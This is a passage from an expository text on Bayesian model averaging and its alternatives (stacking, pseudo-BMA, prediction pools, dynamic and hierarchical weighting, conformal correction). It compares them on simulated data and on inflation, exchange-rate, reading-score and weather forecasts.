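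Another way to blend models is to fit them jointly as a *mixture model*, which estimates the weights and all the parameters at once. Yao and colleagues compared this with stacking of distributions, using three single-predictor regressions and 4 to 50 observations. Stacking predicted better at every sample size and every correlation between the predictors that they tried, and the mixture model took about 30 times as long to run. A mixture model can still be the better choice if each observation comes from one of several processes, because each component then needs to be fitted to its own share of the data.

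### Leaving out observations without refitting

With 15 models and 200 observations, leaving out each observation in turn would take 3,000 fits. *Importance sampling* avoids nearly all of them. The analyst fits each model once, draws parameter values θ_1, …, θ_S from its posterior, and gives each draw a weight of 1/p(y_i | θ_s). Dividing by the likelihood of y_i cancels its effect on the posterior. The weighted average

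p(y_i | y_{−i}) ≈ Σ_s r_s p(y_i | θ_s) / Σ_s r_s, with r_s = 1/p(y_i | θ_s)

then estimates the prediction of y_i from the other observations.

When a head is left out in the coin example, each posterior draw of θ gets weight 1/θ. After seven heads in ten tosses, the posterior mean of 1/θ is 11/7. Its reciprocal, 7/11, is exactly the probability of heads obtained by refitting the model to the other nine tosses.

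The estimate can be poor when y_i is an unusual observation, because a few draws with a tiny likelihood then get very large weights. *Pareto smoothed importance sampling* fits a long-tailed curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest 20 per cent of the weights and replaces them with smoother values. If the curve's shape parameter is above 0.7, the estimate may still be unreliable, and the analyst should refit the model without that observation. The R package loo computes stacking and pseudo-BMA weights, as Stan's *Bayesian Stacking and Pseudo-BMA weights using the loo package* shows.

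*Pseudo-BMA* uses the same left-out predictions in a simpler formula. If L_k is model k's total log score on the left-out observations, its weight is

w_k = exp(L_k) / Σ_j exp(L_j)

This is BMA's formula with equal prior probabilities and L_k in place of the log marginal likelihood. Each prediction uses all but one observation, so a very wide prior distorts the weights far less. But the formula treats L_k as exact, and in the N(3.4, 1) example it gives the same overconfident weights as BMA.

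*Pseudo-BMA+* uses the *Bayesian bootstrap* to allow for uncertainty about L_k. The analyst gives the observations random weights that sum to n, recomputes every model's total score and weight, repeats this many times, and averages the model weights. In the example with 100 observations that average 3.45, Pseudo-BMA+ gives N(3, 1) a weight of about 0.69, similar to the weight from bagging.

With enough data, pseudo-BMA+ still gives all the weight to the closest model, because it scores each model separately. In the single-predictor experiment, it did better than pseudo-BMA but worse than stacking of distributions. Yao and colleagues recommend it as an approximation when stacking would take too much computing.

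### Small samples and the meaning of the weights

Stacking estimates its weights from n left-out predictions, so the weights are noisy when n is small. Yao and colleagues compared left-out log scores with scores on new data for regressions with up to 20 predictors, and found poor agreement when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter. By that rule, an economist with thirty years of annual growth figures could trust stacking only for models with at most six parameters.

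The weights are not probabilities that the models are true. A weight of 0.62 on N(3, 1) is right for forecasting even if the forecaster knows that N(3, 1) is false. A model that predicts fairly well by itself can get zero weight because it adds nothing to the others. If two candidates are identical, stacking can split their combined weight between them in any proportion.

Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021) give another interpretation of the weights in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*. When the models' predictive densities differ greatly at most outcomes, each weight is close to the share of outcomes for which that model has the highest density. This approximation is inaccurate for N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) because they overlap too much. If outcomes come from N(3.4, 1), N(3, 1) has the higher density for the 54 per cent of outcomes below 3.5, but its stacking weight is 0.62.

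Unlike BMA, stacking also does not account for uncertainty about the models. The combined distribution includes the parameter uncertainty within each model but treats the estimated weights as exact. Yoo asks how large stacked prediction sets are compared with those of the individual models, and whether stacking can be proved to find the true or best model.

### Prediction pools and dynamic model averaging

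Leaving out one observation at a time is unsuitable for most time series. If an economist leaves out growth in 2010 but keeps 2011, the later figure helps to predict the earlier one, which would be impossible in a real forecast. Geweke and Amisano (2011) instead choose weights by the log score of past one-step-ahead forecasts. Their *prediction pool* maximises

Σ_t log Σ_k w_k p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, M_k)

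with non-negative weights that sum to one. The same one-step-ahead densities make up the marginal likelihood, but BMA combines them in a different order. BMA multiplies each model's densities over the whole series and then averages over models:

log Σ_k p(M_k) Π_t p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, M_k)

A pool averages the models' predictive densities at each date and then multiplies these averages across dates. One model's good prediction in 2008 can therefore make up for another's poor one that year, and several models can keep substantial weight however long the series is.

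The small-sample problem is worse for pools, since the first forecasts come from models with almost no training data. The forecaster can leave out the first few years when choosing the weights, but then has fewer forecasts to learn from. A forecaster who uses fixed weights also assumes that the models' relative performance is stable.

*Dynamic model averaging* lets the weights change over time. Adrian Raftery, Miroslav Kárný and Pavel Ettler introduced it in 2010 to predict the thickness of metal strip from a rolling mill. After each observation, the new weights are

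w_{k,t} ∝ (w_{k,t−1})^α p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, M_k)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and α is a *forgetting factor* slightly below 1. Raising the old weights to the power α moves them closer together, so old evidence gradually fades. With monthly data and α = 0.99, evidence from five years ago counts 55 per cent as much as evidence from the latest month. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary BMA. In the full method the regression coefficients can drift too, with a forgetting factor of their own.

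This helps when different models are best in different periods, such as when interest rates predict growth well in one decade and share prices do in the next. It does not optimize the blend. In the N(3.4, 1) example with α = 0.99, the log odds of N(3, 1) over N(4, 1) would eventually average 10, with a standard deviation of 7. N(3, 1) would have nearly all the weight most of the time, and N(4, 1) would occasionally get most of it. A smaller α would spread the weights more evenly but make them noisier.

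### Weights that depend on the predictors

Models can also differ in where they predict well, so *hierarchical stacking* (Yao et al., 2021) lets the weights vary with the predictors. In a forecast covering 50 US states, for example, using one set of weights ignores real differences between states, but stacking separately in each state gives very noisy weights where data are scarce.

Hierarchical stacking compromises between the two. It writes the weight of model k in state j as

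w_jk = exp(a_jk) / Σ_l exp(a_jl)

and gives each a_jk a normal prior with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, both estimated from the data. (For one reference model, a_jk is fixed at zero.) If σ_k is near zero, every state gets the same weights. If σ_k is very large, each state is on its own. In between, states with few data stay close to the national average. The total log score on left-out observations plays the part of the log likelihood, and the final weights are posterior means.

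The 2021 paper tests hierarchical stacking on a survey of 3,020 people in Bangladesh with arsenic in their drinking water. Five logistic regressions predicted the probability that each person would switch to a neighbour's well. They differed in how they used arsenic levels, distance to a safe well and education. One that used the plain arsenic level fitted badly at high levels, and hierarchical stacking lowered its weight there. Hierarchical stacking had the best log score and calibration over 50 random splits into 2,000 people for fitting and 1,020 for testing.

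Letting the weights vary without a shared prior gave a better log score than choosing one model, but it had the worst calibration of the four methods. Only 7 per cent of respondents had a high-school education or more, and the weights for that group depended heavily on chance.

The same paper combined eight models of opinion polls for the 2016 US presidential election and scored the forecasts one week ahead. To allow for change over time, it chose the weights using only the previous four weeks of polls. Hierarchical stacking did best, followed by ordinary stacking, separate stacking in each state, and choosing one model. The advantage of hierarchical stacking was largest early in the year and shrank as polls accumulated and the models became more alike. In states with few polls, hierarchical stacking did about as well as ordinary stacking.

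The method still depends on the left-out predictions being similar to the forecasts it will make. Yao and colleagues also advise against letting the weights depend on many predictors, because each observation gives only one noisy comparison of the models at its predictor values.

### Predictively oriented posteriors

A single model with unknown parameters has the same problem as a list of models. As data accumulate, its posterior normally concentrates on the best-fitting parameter value, even when averaging over several values would forecast better. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) changes what the posterior optimises.

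Let Q be a distribution over parameter values. An ordinary posterior is the Q that minimises

−Σ_i ∫ log p(y_i | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior)

The *predictively oriented posterior*, in its simplest form, minimises

−Σ_i log ∫ p(y_i | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior)

The logarithm now applies to the averaged forecast, so the criterion favors parameter values that predict well together. Replacing θ with a list of fixed distributions, such as N(1, 1) to N(8, 1), gives a method close to stacking with a prior on the weights.

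Suppose a predictor has a slope of +2 for a randomly chosen half of the observations and −2 for the other half. An ordinary linear regression gives a slope near zero and includes the effect in the noise term. A predictively oriented posterior can put half its probability near each slope and recover the true distribution of outcomes.

McLatchie and colleagues prove three results for independent data, under technical conditions on the scoring rule and the prior:

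- If the model is correct, the new posterior forecasts almost as well as standard methods in large samples, and the difference shrinks at a rate of about log(n)/√n.
- If some average over parameter values forecasts better than any single value, the new posterior eventually does better than the standard methods and approaches the best such average.
- If some average matches the true process exactly, the forecasts approach the true distribution. With the log score, 95 per cent prediction sets then contain the outcome with a probability that approaches 95 per cent.

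The coverage result requires the best average of the models to match the truth exactly, so it would not apply to averages of N(1, 1) to N(8, 1) when the truth is N(3.4, 1). Coverage may still be close to the stated level when the best average is close to the truth. McLatchie and colleagues tested a regression with 21 parameters on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, predicting redshift, a measure of how far an object's light has stretched. The redshifts had a long upper tail that the regression could not reproduce. Ordinary Bayesian intervals were overconfident at stated levels above 90 per cent, and the new posterior had far better coverage and a better log score.

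The main obstacle is computation. The algorithm moves a group of interacting parameter values until they follow the required distribution, and it needs careful tuning. McLatchie and colleagues say that simple versions are infeasible for models with very many parameters.

### Interval coverage without a true model

A forecaster who mainly needs reliable intervals can keep the BMA weights and correct the intervals afterwards. *CBMA* does this with conformal prediction, which needs no true model. To decide whether a possible outcome y belongs in a 95 per cent prediction set, the analyst does the following:

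1. Add y to the data as if it had occurred.
2. Compute the BMA predictive density at every data point, including the new one, with weights and posteriors that reflect the enlarged data set.
3. Rank the new point's density among all n + 1 densities, from lowest to highest.
4. Keep y in the set if its rank divided by n + 1 is above 0.05.

With 99 observations, the set excludes y only if its density is among the five lowest of the 100. The method assumes that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The real outcome is then equally likely to have any rank, so the set contains it at least 95 per cent of the time, however bad the models are. If no two densities are equal, coverage is also at most 95 per cent plus 1/(n + 1). In practice the analyst checks a grid of possible outcomes and reweights the original posterior draws, as in the leave-one-out shortcut.

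In the N(3.4, 1) example, the conformal correction would widen BMA's large-sample interval to about 0.89 to 5.11, raising its coverage from 93 to 95 per cent. But the interval would still be centred on 3, its length of 4.2 would exceed the 3.9 needed under the true model, and the point forecast wouldn't improve.

*CBMA* proves that if the candidate models include a true one, the expected length of its prediction sets approaches the shortest that any method with guaranteed coverage can achieve. Without a true model, the weights still concentrate on the closest candidate, but the sets may be longer than necessary.

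One test fitted four two-predictor regressions to samples of 50, 100 and 150 districts from California housing data. The conformal sets reached the 80 per cent coverage target on average. The ordinary Bayesian intervals contained more than 80 per cent of outcomes in almost every case, so here the conformal correction made intervals shorter. With 150 districts, the conformal BMA intervals were the shortest. Averaging added about 0.13 seconds to a calculation that took about 0.8 seconds for each model.

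The coverage guarantee holds on average over data sets and new cases, so an 80 per cent interval could contain 90 per cent of prices in cheap districts and 60 per cent in expensive ones. The guarantee also doesn't apply to most economic forecasts, because annual growth figures are not exchangeable when one year's growth affects the next.

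## How the methods compare on data

Simulations can show how much a forecaster gains from averaging when the true process is known, while records of past forecasts show the gain on real problems, where nobody knows whether any of the candidate models was true.

### Twenty-one methods on simulated data

Porwal and Raftery compared 21 methods for regression with many candidate predictors, more than half of them versions of BMA with different priors. They used the same 14 real datasets and the same kind of random splits as in their study of model priors. This time, though, they fitted a regression to each dataset, treated it as the truth, and used it to simulate the outcomes that the methods predicted.

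For Boston house prices, the 103 candidate predictors were first screened down to 30. The largest regression found in which every predictor was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level had 23 predictors and explained 86 per cent of the variance.

The table compares BMA with the single most probable regression, using Porwal and Raftery's results for the three best priors. Point forecasts are scored by root mean squared error and 95 per cent intervals by the interval score. All scores are relative to BMA with the Zellner–Siow prior, an early default for regression, and lower scores are better.

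| Prior | Point forecast, BMA | Point forecast, one model | Interval, BMA | Interval, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = √n | 0.968 | 1.100 | 0.996 | 1.060 |
| Hyper-g | 0.992 | 1.114 | 0.993 | 1.117 |
| Local empirical Bayes | 0.998 | 1.142 | 1.000 | 1.155 |

Choosing one model instead of averaging raised the point forecast error by 12 to 14 per cent and the interval score for forecasts by 6 to 16 per cent. It roughly doubled the interval score for coefficients, because a single regression in effect gives each predictor it drops a zero-width interval at zero, and the score penalizes that heavily if the predictor has a real effect.

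BMA had a much smaller advantage over the *LASSO*, which fits one regression by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. The LASSO and a close relative, the elastic net, gave point forecasts about as good as those of the best versions of BMA. But both usually kept at least twice as many predictors, and neither supplied predictive intervals. BMA with g = √n also took slightly less computing time than the LASSO, which is often chosen for its speed.

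The two worst of the 21 methods were also versions of BMA. One used g = 1, which halves every estimated coefficient. The other took its weights from the Akaike information criterion, which subtracts only 1 from the log likelihood for each added parameter, regardless of sample size.

The design favours BMA because the true regression is always in the candidate set, with normal errors and no missing predictors. The LASSO shares some of this advantage, since it also assumes a linear equation. But BMA can safely concentrate its weight on one regression when that regression is true, and the simulations never test what happens when that regression is false. Stacking might have done well in such a test, but it was not among the 21 methods.

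### Growth in 72 countries

In *Model uncertainty in cross-country growth regressions*, Fernandez, Ley and Steel (2001) applied BMA to economic growth data with 41 candidate predictors. The posterior probability was spread over many regressions, and BMA predicted held-out data better than a single chosen regression did. Raftery and colleagues had found in 1997 that two ways of implementing BMA, Occam's window and MC3, both predicted better than any single regression that an analyst was likely to choose.

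Eicher and colleagues used the same growth data to compare priors within BMA, so their results do not show how BMA compares with other methods. They split the countries at random 400 times, fitting to 80 per cent and predicting the rest. Seventy-two countries were too few to settle which predictors mattered. Under a uniform model prior, the number of predictors with an inclusion probability above one half ranged from 7 to 22, depending on the parameter prior.

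Their preferred prior was a version of the unit information prior that takes its weights from BIC. It had lower squared error than g = √n in 57 per cent of the splits, but g = √n had the better log score in about 62 per cent. There was almost no difference between the two on the *continuous ranked probability score*, which also evaluates the whole predictive distribution but penalizes extreme misses less than the log score does.

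Eicher and colleagues discounted the log scores because a few countries with extreme predictor values could dominate them. That is a good reason if the goal is a point forecast. The log scores matter more to a forecaster who publishes a full distribution, because giving almost no probability to the outcomes of unusual countries is a real fault in a distribution. Judged by log score, the results on the growth data are also closer to those of Porwal and Raftery's simulations, in which g = √n did best.

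### Forecasting inflation

Economists often average forecasts with equal weights, which makes equal weighting a harder benchmark for BMA than choosing one model. Wright (2003), in *Forecasting U.S. Inflation by Bayesian Model Averaging*, compared BMA with equal weighting using 93 regressions. Each regression predicted inflation from its past value and one other variable, such as unemployment, housing starts or the oil price. The data ran from 1960 to 2003, and the forecasts started in 1971. For each forecast, Wright estimated the regressions and their weights using only data up to that date. Some of the figures had since been revised, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly different data.

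All 93 regressions had equal prior probabilities. Wright used the prior width g only to compute the weights. He forecast from each regression's ordinary least-squares coefficients, so the Bayesian and equal-weighted averages differ only in their weights. The table gives mean squared errors relative to that of a regression of inflation on its own past value alone. Core inflation leaves out food and energy.

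| Forecast | BMA, g = 0.5 | BMA, g = 5 | BMA, g = 20 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices, 1 quarter ahead | 0.949 | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Consumer prices, 4 quarters ahead | 0.792 | 0.745 | 0.705 | 0.800 |
| Consumer prices, 8 quarters ahead | 0.834 | 0.803 | 0.768 | 0.839 |
| Core inflation, 1 quarter ahead | 0.962 | 0.973 | 1.046 | 0.962 |
| Consumer prices, 4 quarters ahead, asset prices only | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.918 | 0.900 |

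At a horizon of four quarters, BMA with g = 5 had a mean squared error about 7 per cent lower than that of equal weights. It did better in both halves of the period, with relative errors of 0.736 against 0.793 up to 1986 and 0.810 against 0.852 afterwards. BMA's forecast was also usually closer to the actual value than the equal-weights forecast, and this result was generally significant at the 10 per cent level for horizons of three quarters or more with g at 5 or below.

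The results for g = 20 were more erratic, with the largest gain in the table but also two losses to equal weights, one with core inflation and one with the smaller set of 23 regressions on asset prices. Wright judged 2 and 5 the best values of g overall after seeing the results, which a forecaster in 1971 could not have done. But BMA beat equal weights for most forecasts at every value of g, so choosing g in hindsight does not explain the whole advantage.

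Wright calls the assumption that one of the models is true unrealistic, though perhaps "a useful fiction". If none is true, BMA would normally end up giving almost all its weight to one regression. Wright's method slows this down by using a small g and adjusting for overlap between forecasts. Forecasts for the next four quarters, made every quarter, cover much of the same period, so the method gives each observation only a quarter of its usual weight at that horizon, like a learning rate of ¼.

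Suppose two of the regressions explain 60 and 65 per cent of the sum of squares of inflation over 100 quarters. At a horizon of four quarters, the odds on the better one are 1.3 to 1 with g = 0.5, 3 to 1 with g = 5 and 4.4 to 1 with g = 20. Without the adjustment for overlap, the odds with g = 5 would be 78 to 1. Wright's forecasts therefore used weights between equal weights and those of conventional BMA, and the results support that compromise more than they support conventional BMA.

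### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Estimating weights from past errors adds the error in the weights to the error of the forecasts. For two unbiased forecasts with uncorrelated errors whose variances are 1 and 1.5, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, about 4 per cent more.

If the first weight misses its best value by δ, the error variance rises by δ² times the variance of the difference between the two errors, which is 2.5 here. For normal errors and a weight estimated by least squares from n past forecasts, the average increase is

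s² / (n − 2)

where s² is the lowest achievable error variance, 0.600. With ten past forecasts, the estimated weights give an average error variance of 0.675, which is worse than equal weights. They do better only when there are more than 26 past forecasts, or over 26 years of annual data.

The problem grows quickly with the number of forecasts. With K forecasts, the average increase is

(K − 1) s² / (n − K)

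Estimating weights for ten forecasts from 30 past errors would raise the error variance by 45 per cent. Equal weights avoid this increase, and they lose little accuracy when the forecasts are about equally good.

The calculation also assumes that the error variances never change. James Stock and Mark Watson tested many single-predictor models of inflation and output growth in the G7 countries. According to Wright, they found that models that did well in one period often had little or no advantage in the next. Weights learned from the first period can then be worse than no information. Stock and Watson got their best forecasts by simply averaging across models.

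BMA does not estimate each weight freely, so the formula above does not apply to it directly. With equal prior probabilities and a small g, its weights stay close to equal until the evidence is fairly strong.

Wright shows that equal weights cannot be the best choice in general. If we add the average of the first two forecasts to the list as a new forecast, equal weights on the longer list give those two forecasts more influence than the others, although the average adds no new information. Near-copies of a model cause the same problem for BMA with equal prior probabilities.

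### Forecasting exchange rates

Exchange rates are much harder to predict than inflation. The usual benchmark is a forecast of no change, called a *random walk*. Wright (2003), in *Bayesian Model Averaging and Exchange Rate Forecasts*, forecast four currencies against the US dollar from 1993 to 2002. The candidate models for monthly data were the random walk and ten regressions, each on a single predictor such as relative interest rates or stock prices.

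The table gives mean squared errors for forecasts 12 months ahead, relative to the random walk.

| Currency | BMA, g = 1 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian dollar | 0.877 | 0.799 |
| German mark, later the euro | 0.944 | 1.026 |
| Japanese yen | 0.995 | 1.055 |
| British pound | 1.002 | 1.030 |

BMA did better than equal weights for three of the four currencies. For the Canadian dollar, equal weights did better at every horizon and for every value of g that Wright tried, with both monthly and quarterly data. Across all currencies and horizons, the error of BMA with g = 1 ranged from 12 per cent below the random walk's to about 2 per cent above it.

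We can learn less about weighting from these results than from the inflation results, because the prior in this study also shrinks the coefficients within each regression, by half when g = 1. BMA's forecasts therefore stay close to no change. At a one-year horizon, the root mean square of its forecast changes was at most 1.54 per cent. Shrinkage protects against false patterns in the yen and the pound, but it reduces the gain where the predictors work, as they apparently did for the Canadian dollar. A fairer test of the weights would have compared BMA with an equally weighted average of the same shrunken forecasts.

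The gains were also uneven over time. BMA beat the random walk in both 1993–1997 and 1998–2002 for 9 of the 16 combinations of currency and horizon with quarterly data, and for 8 of 16 with monthly data. It never lost in both periods. At horizons of two years or more, however, it consistently did worse than the random walk.

Wright also averaged over every combination of predictors, which gave 512 models for the monthly data and 131,072 for the quarterly data. The forecasts were similar and, on balance, slightly worse. A longer candidate list lets BMA include regressions that use several predictors together, but it also increases the risk of fitting noise.

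### BMA and stacking on reading scores

Kaplan applied both BMA and stacking to the reading scores of 15-year-olds in the United States, using the 2018 round of PISA, an international survey of pupils' skills. BMA averaged over regressions on 19 predictors, which allow 524,288 combinations. Stacking used only four regressions, each containing one group of predictors:

- sex, family background and possessions
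- attitudes to reading and perceived difficulty
- study strategies, motivation and well-being
- feedback, teachers' interest and a sense of belonging at school

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of predicted and actual scores was 0.015 for BMA, 0.016 for stacking and 0.018 for both pseudo-BMA and pseudo-BMA+.

This is weak evidence for BMA over stacking. BMA could put family background, study strategies and attitudes to reading in one regression, while stacking could only blend the forecasts of separate regressions. The score also compares the two distributions as a whole, so shuffling the predictions among the pupils would make the individual forecasts useless without changing the score.

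The comparison among the other weightings is fairer, because they all used the same four regressions. The regression on attitudes to reading had a total log score on left-out pupils about 108 higher than the one on study strategies and motivation. Pseudo-BMA therefore gave it all the weight, and pseudo-BMA+ gave it 0.995. Stacking gave it 0.59 and gave 0.41 to the regression on study strategies and motivation, which was clearly worse by itself but contained different information. Stacking's lower divergence fits this explanation, although the difference is only 0.002.

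Kaplan doubts that the true model is among the candidates in problems like this one. The choice of priors made almost no difference. Across all 40 combinations of parameter and model priors, the divergence was 0.015 and the average log loss ranged from 5.841 to 5.844.

### Weather forecasts called BMA

Weather forecasters use the name "Bayesian model averaging" for a method that calculates the weights differently. A forecasting centre runs a physical model of the atmosphere several times, with different starting conditions or different versions of the model. The runs form an *ensemble*, and their spread gives a rough idea of the uncertainty but is usually too narrow.

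Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues proposed a correction in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (2005). They place a normal distribution around each run's forecast f_k, after correcting its bias, and take a weighted average of these distributions:

p(y) = Σ_k w_k N(y; a_k + b_k f_k, σ²)

They estimate a_k and b_k by regressing past temperatures on past forecasts. They then choose the weights and σ by maximum likelihood over a recent training period of a few weeks, which means maximising

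Σ_t log Σ_k w_k N(y_t; a_k + b_k f_{k,t}, σ²)

where t runs over the past forecasts at all the weather stations. The sum over models is inside the logarithm, as it is in stacking of distributions and prediction pools, so the weights reward runs that forecast well together.

Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues tested Bayesian model averaging on 48-hour forecasts of surface temperature in the Pacific Northwest from January to June 2000. Its predictive distributions were much better calibrated than the raw ensemble. Its 90 per cent intervals were on average 66 per cent shorter than intervals based on past temperatures alone, so the better calibration did not come from very wide intervals. The root mean squared error of its point forecasts was 7 per cent lower than that of the best ensemble run and 8 per cent lower than that of the ensemble mean.

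These are good results for a fitted mixture, but they do not test posterior model probabilities, because the method never computes a marginal likelihood and needs no prior over the models. Its success is also partly due to the bias correction and to σ, which adds the forecast error that the ensemble spread leaves out. None of the runs describes the atmosphere exactly, and the method does not require a true model. Ordinary BMA could have produced poor forecasts from the same data if thousands of observations had pushed nearly all the weight onto one run.

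### Sample size, closeness and stability

**Sample size** matters most when choosing between BMA and a single model. The growth data leave many regressions plausible, and averaging over them predicted better than choosing one. More data usually reduce this advantage by concentrating the weight on fewer models. They also make the forecast less sensitive to the priors, as in the PISA example. When comparing BMA with equal weights, the relevant sample size is the number of past forecasts, and a few dozen may be too few for BMA to do better.

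Averaging does not necessarily help when the weights are spread across models. In Kaplan's analysis the most probable regression had a posterior probability of only 0.35, but eight predictors had inclusion probabilities of 1.00 after rounding, and the regressions differed mainly in which weaker predictors they included. Their forecasts were therefore probably similar, so choosing one regression would have lost little accuracy.

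The choice between BMA and stacking depends on how close the candidate models are to the true process. When the candidates include a regression close to the truth, BMA can give it most of the weight with little loss, as in the simulations by Porwal and Raftery. Stacking gains more when useful information is divided among the candidates, as in the simulations by Clarke and by Yao and colleagues. With PISA data, a larger regression can combine that information, but physical models of the atmosphere are hard to merge.

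**Instability** is a problem for every method that learns weights from past data. The weather method limits it by using only recent weeks, which provide enough data because many stations report every day. Economists with quarterly data have too few observations to discard old ones so freely. Strong shrinkage towards equal weights is a reasonable substitute, and it worked for US inflation in both halves of Wright's sample. Wright still warned in 2003 that inflation had fallen below its level of the previous thirty years and might behave differently there, in which case the past performance of BMA and equal weights would not be a reliable guide.
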